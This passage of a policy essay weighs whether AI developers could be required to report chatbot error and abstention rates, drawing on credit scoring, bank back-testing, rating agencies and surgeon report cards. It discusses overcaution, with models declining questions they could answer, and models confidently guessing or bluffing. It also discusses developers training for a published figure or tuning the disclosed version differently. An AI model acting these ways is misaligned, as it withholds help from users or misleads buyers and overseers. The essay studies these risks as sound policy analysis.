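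Copying the approval process would be much harder because reviews take so long. Almarie and colleagues found that in 2024 the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) device and 372 days for a De Novo one. AI developers would often replace a model before a year-long review of it ended. IDx-DR's makers froze the software before the trial and agreed with the FDA on which later changes would need a new review. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, when they sought clearance for version 2.3, they tested it on images from the original trial's participants, with "diagnosability" as a main measure alongside sensitivity and specificity. AI developers could likewise rerun a fixed test at each update, although the questions would need replacing from time to time.

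## What credit scoring rules disclose, and to whom

Credit scoring looks like a closer precedent for chatbots than eye screening is. Lenders apply scores to most adults, the people they score can't check the predictions, and since the 1970s US law has specified what lenders must disclose. These rules don't require anyone to publish how often the scores behind ordinary US loan decisions are wrong. Other parts of the credit system do produce such figures, but for different readers.

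| Who receives it | What they receive | Does it show how often predictions come true? |
|---|---|---|
| A refused applicant in the US | Main reasons, the score used, and a right to dispute the data behind it | No |
| A US lender and its supervisor | The lender's own validation results | Yes, but nobody has to publish them |
| The public | Predicted and actual default rates from banks that use their own models to set their capital | Yes |
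| Bond investors | Default rates for each grade a rating agency awards | Yes |

### What a refused applicant learns

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the main reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, such as overdue debts or an income too low for the loan. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

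The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit score to disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered the applicant's score. The lender must also name the agency that supplied the credit report, so that the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes.

If the notice gives a score of 640 on a scale from 300 to 850 and lists high credit card balances as the reason, the applicant knows what to work on. But the notice doesn't have to include the share of people with a score of 640 who fail to repay, or how many of the people this lender turns away would have repaid.

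The right to dispute applies to one file at a time. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. This suits credit reports because the next lender sees the corrected file. But a person who gets a false answer about a drug dose from a chatbot has usually acted on it before anyone could dispute it.

### The FTC's count of errors in credit reports

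Credit reporting agencies don't have to publish an error rate for their files, so Congress ordered the FTC to measure one. For the study, released in 2013, the FTC worked with 1,001 people chosen to match the general public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped each person review their reports from the three national agencies, 2,968 in all. Participants disputed the errors they found. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, rescored the reports, and the FTC compared the old reports and scores with the new ones.

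The study produced several rates:

- 26% of participants identified an error that might affect their score, according to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*.
- 20% had at least one report changed after a dispute, according to the FTC.
- 13% saw a score change as a result.
- About 5% had an error that could have made them pay more for products such as car loans.
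- One in 250 had a score change of more than 100 points.

All five rates have the same denominator and differ only in how they define an error. CDIA, the credit reporting industry's trade association, quotes the FTC's figure as "just" 5%. A consumer group could quote the 26% with equal accuracy. Counting by report instead of by person would give an even lower figure. If each of the roughly 50 people in the 5% group had the error on only one report, the error affected 1.7% of reports.

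These figures only approximate the true error rate. An agency must delete an item it can't verify, so some of the changed reports may have been right to begin with. The figures may also miss some errors, because people have little reason to dispute a mistake that helps them, such as a missing late payment. The figure for very large changes is based on about four participants, too few to say whether the real rate is nearer one in 100 or one in 1,000.

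The study also measured errors in the data used to calculate credit scores, not errors in the scores' predictions. Someone with an accurate file can get a low score and still repay every loan. The study is still a useful precedent for independent measurement, because a public body chose the sample and method and published results that the industry had no duty to produce.

### Validation by lenders and their supervisors

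Regulation B defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound, credit scoring system". To meet the definition, a lender has to build the system on data from a reasonably recent period about both applicants who proved creditworthy and applicants who didn't. The lender must also validate the system by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it from time to time.

A lender needs to meet the definition only if it wants its system to use an applicant's age as a predictive factor. A lender that leaves age out can use an unvalidated score without breaching this part of the rule. Regulation B doesn't require either kind of lender to publish its results.

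For banks, the fuller expectations came from SR 11-7, guidance on managing model risk that US regulators issued in 2011. People still cite it as a template for AI governance, but three federal agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded a 1997 guide for bank examiners specifically on credit scoring models.

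The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps outcomes analysis, the practice most relevant here. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If the results persistently fall outside limits the bank has set, it may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed.

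A bank that ignores the guidance won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, but supervisors can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a machine-learning model that predicts defaults, but not the chatbot that answers the same bank's customers.

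The OCC, which regulates national banks, addresses the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to chief executives and examiners, among others. Anyone can read the guidance, but it doesn't require banks to publish their validation findings. The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use, and from December 2027 suppliers will have to declare accuracy levels to lenders instead of applicants.

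Banks often buy models from vendors that keep their code and data secret. In their guidance, the agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to monitor such a model and compare its outputs with outcomes. A hospital could easily do the same with a drug-dose tool, without the developer's help, by keeping the tool's answers and having a pharmacist check a random sample.

### Predicted and actual defaults at HSBC's Hong Kong subsidiary

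The best public figures come from bank capital rules, which have little to do with consumer protection. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. Supervisors allow some banks to estimate the risk with their own models, which give each borrower's probability of default over the next year.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes international banking standards, which countries then put into their own rules. Pillar 3 of these standards covers public disclosure. The Committee's stated aim for it is market discipline, or pressure from investors and others who can compare banks' risks.

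Banks that use their own models must publish an annual back-test, which compares past predictions with outcomes. In the Basel Committee's template, a bank sorts its borrowers into bands by predicted probability of default. For each band, it reports the average prediction, the number of borrowers at the start and end of the year, the number who defaulted, and an average default rate over at least five years. It must also explain differences between predicted and actual rates over at least the last three years. The EU's banking regulator repeats this requirement in its own instructions (EBA, 2026).

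This in effect requires banks to disclose calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match results. HSBC's Hong Kong subsidiary published such tables for 2025. The one below covers people who carry a balance on credit cards and similar accounts. The observed rates are ratios of the bank's counts and exclude accounts opened during the year.

| Predicted band | Average prediction | Accounts at start of year | Defaults | Observed rate | Historical average |
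|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15% | 0.11% | 846,041 | 1,061 | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| 0.15% to 0.25% | 0.23% | 99,113 | 272 | 0.27% | 0.22% |
| 0.25% to 0.5% | 0.40% | 189,619 | 898 | 0.47% | 0.38% |
| 0.5% to 0.75% | 0.58% | 57,384 | 507 | 0.88% | 0.57% |
| 0.75% to 2.5% | 1.34% | 277,568 | 3,488 | 1.26% | 1.22% |
| 2.5% to 10% | 4.47% | 110,624 | 5,124 | 4.63% | 3.65% |
| 10% and above | 27.96% | 43,053 | 7,724 | 17.94% | 14.53% |

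The model ranks people well, since the observed default rate rises with each riskier band, but its predicted rates are less reliable. In the riskiest band, it predicted that about 28% of accounts would default, and 18% did.

HSBC describes its models as "generally conservative", and in total they did predict more defaults across the seven bands (about 22,950) than occurred (19,074). But the riskiest band accounts for all of the difference. In the other six combined, about 4% more accounts defaulted than predicted, and the observed rate was above the prediction in five of them. A single overall figure would have hidden this, just as a chatbot could look well calibrated on average while being overconfident in its highest-confidence answers.

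The historical averages in the last column help explain the gaps between predicted and observed default rates. In the 0.5% to 0.75% band, the observed rate was about 50% higher than predicted, far more than chance would produce if each account defaulted independently. But the historical average almost exactly matches the prediction, so the gap probably reflects a bad 2025 for these borrowers rather than a bad model. In the riskiest band, the historical average is only about half the prediction, which suggests the estimates are consistently cautious. Some of that caution is deliberate, because capital rules require banks to add a safety margin to their estimates. The text beside the table doesn't separate this margin from error.

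A regulator could ask AI developers for almost the same table, listing bands of stated confidence, the number of answers in each band and the share that were right. A public body can then add comparisons between firms. The EBA's *Credit Risk parameters annex* (2026) lists actual default rates beside predicted ones for each country where more than three banks report, with a median and quartiles, so a reader can see whether one bank is unusual.

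The disclosure has limits as a model for AI. It covers only banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so it leaves out credit bureaus, Fair Isaac and most online lenders. It also covers only people who got credit. A bank that refused nearly everyone could still report excellent results, because the template has no equivalent of the answer rate to show how many applicants the bank turned away.

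### Default statistics from rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade companies, governments and bonds by how likely they are to repay. The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* requires agencies that register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to supply performance statistics over short, medium and long periods. The SEC's form puts these statistics in Exhibit 1, which the rating agency must make public. The Japanese agency JCR's disclosure page, *Form NRSRO, Credit Rating Histories*, has an Exhibit 1 dated March 2026 and a file of past ratings.

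At first the SEC left much of the calculation to the rating agencies. In *Action Needed to Improve Rating Agency Registration Program and Performance-Related Disclosures* (2010), the US government's audit office, the GAO, called for improvement, and in 2014 the SEC prescribed a common method. An agency now takes all the ratings it had in place one, three and ten years ago and shows what has happened to the ratings in each grade since, including the shares that defaulted and the shares it withdrew. Withdrawals resemble abstentions, and if agencies could leave them out, an agency could improve its record by dropping a struggling borrower.

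How accurate credit ratings look depends on how long before default they are checked. S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Financial Services Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) covers seven defaults in 2024. S&P rated six of these companies CCC or below, near the bottom of its scale, when they defaulted, and the other had no rating by then. A year earlier, most had been in the B category. The ratings look almost perfect on the day of default, but an investor who bought the bonds a year earlier would have had much less warning.

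The same study reports that the default rate among companies with investment-grade ratings, the safer half of the scale, fell from 0.12% in 2023 to zero in 2024. The 2023 rate came from two defaults, which implies that about 1,700 companies had these ratings. With that many companies, a true default rate as high as about 0.18% could plausibly produce a year with no defaults, so the fall isn't evidence that the ratings improved.

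KBRA, a US agency, reports that 153 of the 48,123 ratings it assigned between 2011 and 2025 ended in default. It had first rated 90 of these below investment grade and 63 investment grade. Whether 63 is a lot depends on how many investment-grade ratings KBRA gave. If it gave 40,000, about 0.16% of them defaulted, compared with 1.1% of the rest. The agency's separate default study, KBRA (2026), provides the default rates needed to judge this, by rating category over one, three, five and ten years.

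SEC Rule 17g-7 (eCFR, *Disclosure requirements*) comes closer to requiring a confidence level on each answer. When a rating agency issues or changes a rating, it must publish with it a form that includes the expected probability of default. Investors can compare that probability with the agency's record. The SEC also examines the agencies every year and publishes its main findings, most recently in April 2026, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*.

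### People without a score

A credit scoring system abstains when it has too little recent information about someone. In 2015, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated how many adults this affected, but part of the estimate was badly wrong. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) gives the new figures.

| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
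|---|---|---|---|
| With a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| With a credit record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| With no credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The CFPB's original data left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the bureau counted millions of people as having no record when their records were too thin or too old to score. The correction roughly halved the number of "credit invisible" adults, from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. The share of all adults without a score hardly changed, going from about 19% to 18%. By 2020 that share was about 12.5%, or some 32 million people.

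The widely cited 11% figure stood for ten years. The estimate of how many people had no score held up because it depended only on whether a score existed, while the breakdown by reason depended on why one didn't. A count of a chatbot's abstentions would probably also be more reliable than a breakdown of the reasons for them, since it is easier to see that a model declined than to tell why.

The number of people without a score also depends on the scoring company, because each sets its own rule for what counts as too little information. The CFPB calls these people "unscored" instead of "unscorable" because another model might score them. A company could cut its abstention rate by scoring people with less information in their files, but it would probably be guessing more unless it also found better data.

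Abstention can harm the person who goes unscored. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Insights from the CFPB's Latest Report on Credit Invisibility* (2025) notes that having no credit record can significantly affect someone's access to financial products. A lender that turns such a person away loses one possible customer, while the applicant may miss out on a home or a car without having done anything that predicts default. Under Regulation B, the lender can give "no credit file" as its reason, which is accurate but does not improve the applicant's position.

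So the usual practice of scoring an abstention as zero reflects the interests of whoever uses the prediction. When a nurse asks a drug-dose tool a question and it abstains, the nurse loses a few minutes. If a hospital used a model to decide which patients to see first, and it abstained on people with sparse medical records, those patients would have to wait. For tools that make judgments about people, a disclosure rule should require developers to report whom the tool abstains on as well as how often.

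### Whether publication changed the models

Banks have a reason to keep their published default predictions low, because lower predictions reduce the capital they must hold. In HSBC's table, HK$100 of credit with a predicted default rate of 2.5% to 10% counts as about HK$103 when the bank calculates its capital requirement, compared with HK$48 in the next band down.

Research suggests that banks respond to this incentive. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used German loan records to compare banks' predictions with actual defaults. In the 2016 working paper version, the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. They also charged higher interest on loans they assessed with their own models, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they had estimated. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos,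 2018) found that when several banks shared a large US loan, those with less capital tended to report a lower probability of default for the same borrower.

These studies are about capital requirements rather than publication, and most of the loans predate the current back-testing template, which the Basel Committee introduced in 2015. So they can't show whether the template has made banks more honest, and no study appears to have isolated its effect. HSBC's overestimates are consistent with the template having worked, but equally consistent with strict supervision.

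Credit rating agencies had published default studies for many years before the 2008 financial crisis, and these showed that top-rated corporate bonds very rarely defaulted. But that record was a poor guide to the agencies' ratings of mortgage securities, a newer product. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' record on corporate bonds had lent credibility to their ratings of mortgage securities. A general chatbot's published error rate could likewise lead people to trust its answers to one kind of question because it did well on another.

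The clearest gains have been in reporting. Investors can now compare agencies by a common method, and anyone can calculate whether "generally conservative" is a fair description of HSBC's models. The German study also suggests that rewarding AI developers for self-reported figures is risky. If a low error rate won a developer lighter regulation or a hospital contract, the developer would have a reason to understate it, much as the banks did. Researchers could detect this at the banks because they had the outcomes as well as the predictions.

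### Defaults are visible, and wrong answers often are not

A lender doesn't have to investigate whether a borrower has defaulted, because the payments stop. Under the usual definition, a loan is in default once a payment is 90 days overdue. The bank can fill in the HSBC table from its own accounts, and it can't easily hide a default from its auditors for long.

A conversation with a chatbot ends the same way whether the dose it gave was right or wrong, so developers can't wait a year and back-test its answers from ordinary use, as lenders can with credit scores. Someone has to check a sample of real answers or use test questions with known answers.

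An AI model's abstentions, however, are easier to check than a bank's refusals. When a bank refuses an applicant, it rarely learns whether that person would have repaid, so it can't count its mistaken refusals. A tester can ask a chatbot for its best guess after it says "I don't know" and check the guess against the reference answer. Doing this for every abstention in a test would show how many prevented an error and how many withheld a right answer.

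## Whether mandatory reporting would change how models are trained

A patient who asks a chatbot about a dose will probably never look up its error rate, but a disclosure mandate can still help that patient if it leads the developer to change the model. For that to happen, the developer has to publish the rate, someone whose opinion matters to the developer has to react, the developer has to aim for a better rate, and training has to be able to achieve it. There is good evidence that training can achieve it. It is much less certain that anyone would react strongly enough, because developers already have other published figures to improve.

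### Why common tests reward guessing

Those other figures are mostly scores on well-known benchmarks, and OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination argues that they push models towards guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

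The paper describes two similar hypothetical models. One signals when it is unsure and never invents an answer, while the other always guesses. The guesser gets the higher benchmark score, so a team that chooses the version with the best score will keep it.

The paper also checks how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention, including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts). Nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where a model grades replies from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower under the grading guide than a fair reply that contains invented facts.

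The paper argues that one more hallucination test would probably achieve little, because abstaining lowers a model's score on nearly all the other tests. A developer can use a single test to fix a habit such as starting too many replies with "Certainly", since fixing it doesn't lower scores elsewhere.

Suppose a developer averages its model's scores on ten tests of 100 questions each. On each test the model is unsure about 20 questions and would guess 5 of them right. Nine of the tests count only right answers, so guessing adds 5 points to each score. The tenth also subtracts a point per error, so guessing gains 5 points and loses 15. Guessing still raises the average by 3.5 points. Abstaining would produce a higher average only if the tenth test subtracted more than about 3.3 points per error or got enough extra weight in the average.

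A mandatory error rate would be one more test alongside existing benchmarks. It would strongly influence training if hospitals wrote it into contracts, but would have almost no effect if nobody looked at it. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and stating those penalties in the instructions, as India's engineering entrance exams do. A disclosure law would not make this change, because researchers and companies decide how to score most benchmarks.

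Some of them have started to change their scoring anyway. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests, with 10% of the weight on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% on avoiding errors there. It measures avoiding errors as one minus the share of misses that are wrong answers, and misses include abstentions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on all 40, its expected accuracy is 70% and every miss is an error, so it gets 7 index points for accuracy and none for avoiding errors. If it abstains on all 40, it gets 6 points for accuracy and the full 5 for avoiding errors, or 11 in total. That four-point difference is larger than the gap between the top two models in September, which was three points on an earlier version of the index.

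The formula can also reward too much caution. If the model had a 90% chance of being right on each of those 40 questions, it would earn about 9.6 points by answering them but 11 by abstaining. A regulator would give developers the same reason to withhold good answers if its main figure were the share of misses that are errors rather than abstentions.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this gives the model an incentive to guess when it is uncertain.

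*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) proposes a different reward, called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is

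p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q²

The model's average reward is highest when q, its stated chance of being right, equals p, its true chance. A model with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30% and −0.4 if it states 100%. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

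*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty for misplaced certainty must have a limit. A common alternative uses a logarithmic penalty, which has no limit. Under that rule, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19 by answering honestly, but it could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, the honest answer averages 0.25, so the model would score lower by deliberately answering wrong.

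In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it with little loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, accuracy was about 62% with RLCR and 63% with the ordinary reward. The average gap between stated confidence and results was 3 percentage points with RLCR and 37 with the ordinary reward. A model with 63% accuracy would have a 37-point gap if it claimed to be certain every time. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

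RLCR does not itself make a model abstain. Someone still has to show users the confidence figure or program the product to withhold answers whose confidence is below a threshold.

### Rewarding abstention directly

The other approach gives abstentions their own reward. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected reward only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The paper reports that this cut hallucinations by 28.9% and raised an overall truthfulness score by 21.1%, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

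Terven and colleagues had less success in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-14B with penalties that varied with the confidence threshold stated in the question, then tested whether it would respond to thresholds it hadn't seen in training. They ran each of four versions of the training three times and found no consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions on a single machine, so the result is weak evidence of what a large developer could do. The separate answer checker they trained did better on trivia. A developer under pressure to report a lower rate could therefore add a checker to its product without changing how it trains the model, which would help the product's users but not companies that build on the model without the checker.

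Results from released models also suggest that large reductions in error rates are possible. Per hundred SimpleQA questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got two fewer right than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong. The two models differ in other ways, so training for abstention may not explain the whole difference. But if a developer can avoid 49 wrong answers by giving up two right ones, nearly every user should want that.

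### What happened after outsiders published a rate

The AA-Omniscience benchmark offers a rough test of what publicity does without a mandate. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's new model was the most accurate of 40 tested. But of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 88%, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* put the figure at 91% for a smaller Google model and said that it would almost always try to bluff.

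The next models did much better. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the error share fell by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The table takes accuracy figures for those two models from a later Artificial Analysis results page and uses the earlier estimate from Carbon's net score for its accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from the others, without accounting for partly correct answers.

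| Model | Benchmark version | Accuracy | Error share of misses | Overall error rate | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 88% | 39% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 50% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58.6% | 11% | 4.6% | 7% |

Argon scores 4% on version 1.1, but the questions changed, so the fall from 88% to 15% is the fairer comparison. Per hundred questions, Argon gave about 6 fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro and about 31 fewer wrong ones. The error rate on questions the model answered fell by two-thirds, so Argon was also better at choosing which questions to answer.

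The benchmark's new grader probably accounts for little of such a large fall. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it in August and updated the graders of two other tests, most models' Intelligence Index scores changed by less than a point.

The timing is consistent with Google changing its models because of publicity, and Google also stood to gain on the index. Under the current weights, cutting the error share from 88% to 15% raises a model's score by about 3.7 points, while losing 6 points of accuracy lowers it by 0.6. But Google does not appear to have said why its models changed. It may have been responding to OpenAI's paper on guessing, which came out two months before the benchmark, or to private complaints from business customers.

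Google was also already working on factual accuracy. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own closed-book test, and 55% fewer on its search test. But the error share of misses on AA-Omniscience was 88% for both models. Gemini 3 Pro could apparently answer more questions correctly, but was just as likely to guess when it couldn't. So the general work on accuracy doesn't explain the later fall in that share. I think Google probably made abstention a training goal in 2026, partly because of published scores.

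One result suggests the improvement may have been narrow. In initial runs of The Decoder's fact-checking test, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro had. The outlet gave few details, and checking claims is a different skill from recalling facts. Still, a developer could produce this pattern by training for the published figure and little else.

Other developers responded differently to the same publicity. OpenAI's errors fell from 86% of misses for GPT-5.5 in June to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic's rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, while the share of questions answered correctly rose from 65.4% to 67.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, which left its net score about the same. That change would leave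 a hospital worse off, but a user who checks every answer might welcome it.

Outsiders had already published rates for all these models, so a mandate would have added little public information about them. It would matter more for products that nobody tests independently, such as a drug-dose tool sold to a few dozen hospitals.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. After the newspaper Newsday won a lawsuit, the state released rates for individual surgeons too. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, a drop of 41%.

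Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) asked in *Is More Information Better?* whether patients had really benefited. Surgeons might have been turning away the sickest patients, and risk adjustment may miss some of what a surgeon can see. The researchers used Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with states that did not. They also looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, not only those who had surgery, because a surgeon can't improve that group's results by refusing to operate.

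Dranove and colleagues found that bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients after the report cards appeared. Sicker patients had worse outcomes, and spending on care rose. They concluded that the report cards had done harm overall, at least in the short run. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors published in 1996, Schneider and Epstein found that 63% of heart surgeons were less willing to operate on severely ill patients because of the reports.

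Patients hardly used the figures. Schneider and Epstein's 1998 survey of people who had had the operation in Pennsylvania found that only 12% knew of the report before surgery. Fewer than 1% knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said it had mattered much to their choice. Surgeons did react. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, separated the effect of losing patients from the effect of learning how one compares with colleagues. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to that comparison as to profit.

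That makes it more plausible that developers would react, even if few users read the figures. An AI company already knows its own error rate, but it may not know how its next product compares with rivals' on the same questions. The study also shows a risk of reporting, because a model that declines hard questions is doing what the surgeons did. Unlike New York, a regulator of AI can put the same questions to every model and count the ones each declines.

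### Restaurant grades and trans-fat labels

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades of A, B or C in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. For years this was one of the most cited successes of mandatory disclosure.

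The health result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reanalysed it with more hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades began, so hospital admissions in Los Angeles would have fallen anyway. The same analysis showed the same apparent benefit in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

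The rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence than the fall in illness seemed to be, because inspectors who know that 90 points earns an A may round up an 89. For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to credit a mandate with a fall in error rates that began before it. Gemini's error share was already falling steeply without a mandate. To find out whether its rule works, a regulator should collect figures for a year or two before the rule starts and keep testing some products that the rule doesn't cover.

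Trans-fat labelling has a better record. From January 2006 the FDA required packaged foods in the US to list their trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Mozaffarian, Jacobson and Greenstein (2010) examined 83 products that companies had reformulated. Trans fat fell below half a gram per serving in 95% of the supermarket products, and in most cases saturated fat rose by less than trans fat fell. Vesper and colleagues (2012) found that trans fats in the blood of white American adults fell 58% between 2000 and 2009.

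Labelling can't explain the whole drop in trans fat, because New York City and other places restricted it in restaurants during the same years, and companies also faced lawsuits and bad press. But when Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of food labelling more broadly, they also found that manufacturers had cut trans fat by about 64% and salt by about 9%, with no clear change in most of the other ingredients studied.

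Trans fat was unusually easy for companies to cut. They had substitutes, shoppers lost nothing they valued, and a firm could advertise "0 grams". The rule allowed that claim for anything under half a gram per serving, so a company could also qualify by shrinking the serving. Lowering a model's error rate is harder when the model must decline questions to do it, because users notice the missing answers. Trans fat is the closer comparison if training can reduce errors with almost no loss of correct answers, as with gpt-5-thinking-mini, but the surgeons are the closer comparison if many correct answers would be lost.

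### Whether users want a model that abstains

People respond to some warnings. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Exact wording therefore matters, and a count of hedged answers would include hedges that do little to protect anyone.

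Users may dislike a warning even when it helps them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied heavily on a model's answers even when the answers carried no expression of certainty. They also found that the human raters whose judgments developers use to train chatbots were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. If a developer trains on such ratings, this bias pushes the model towards sounding certain. To counter it, a reporting mandate would have to influence training more strongly than the ratings do.

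Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in 2025 that users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. He may be right about a rate that high, but the 30% is extrapolated from research on obscure facts. Most everyday requests, such as rewriting an email, give a model little reason to abstain. Gemini's recent models decline many questions on the AA-Omniscience benchmark because its developer, Artificial Analysis, chose difficult ones.

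A hospital that may have to pay for a wrong dose has reason to prefer a model that abstains, even if its nurses find the abstentions annoying. A mandate is therefore more likely to affect training through large buyers like this than through consumers choosing a chatbot. A developer that sells the same model to both could tune it for hospitals and use different instructions in its consumer app. The rates disclosed for the hospital version would then be a poor guide to how the app behaves.

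### When an abstention withholds a useful answer

The main risk of a mandate is that developers would reduce errors by training models to decline questions they could have answered well. A parent who asks at night whether a child can take two common medicines together may have no pharmacist to call. If the model declines a question it would have answered correctly, the parent has to guess or trust a worse source. Error rates don't count such abstentions, and nobody sues over them.

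Asking a model for its best guess after each abstention would show how many right answers it withheld. Suppose the drug-dose tool that abstained on 300 of 3,000 questions would have been right on 270 of them. It would then have withheld nine right answers for every error it prevented. That is too cautious if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, but sensible if a wrong answer does twenty times as much.

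Researchers also have some evidence that a model can avoid both kinds of mistake. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable questions and questions that had no definite answer or lacked a necessary document. Before producing any text, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, even though their internal activity contained information that could distinguish these from the answerable ones. Parts in the earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and later parts counteracted it too weakly.

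Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small add-on program to read the activity of those parts and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points better than the model's own, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. So some needless abstentions happen because the model makes poor use of information it already has. But a question with no answer is different from one whose answer the model has forgotten or never learned, and the study doesn't establish that the add-on would work as well on drug doses.

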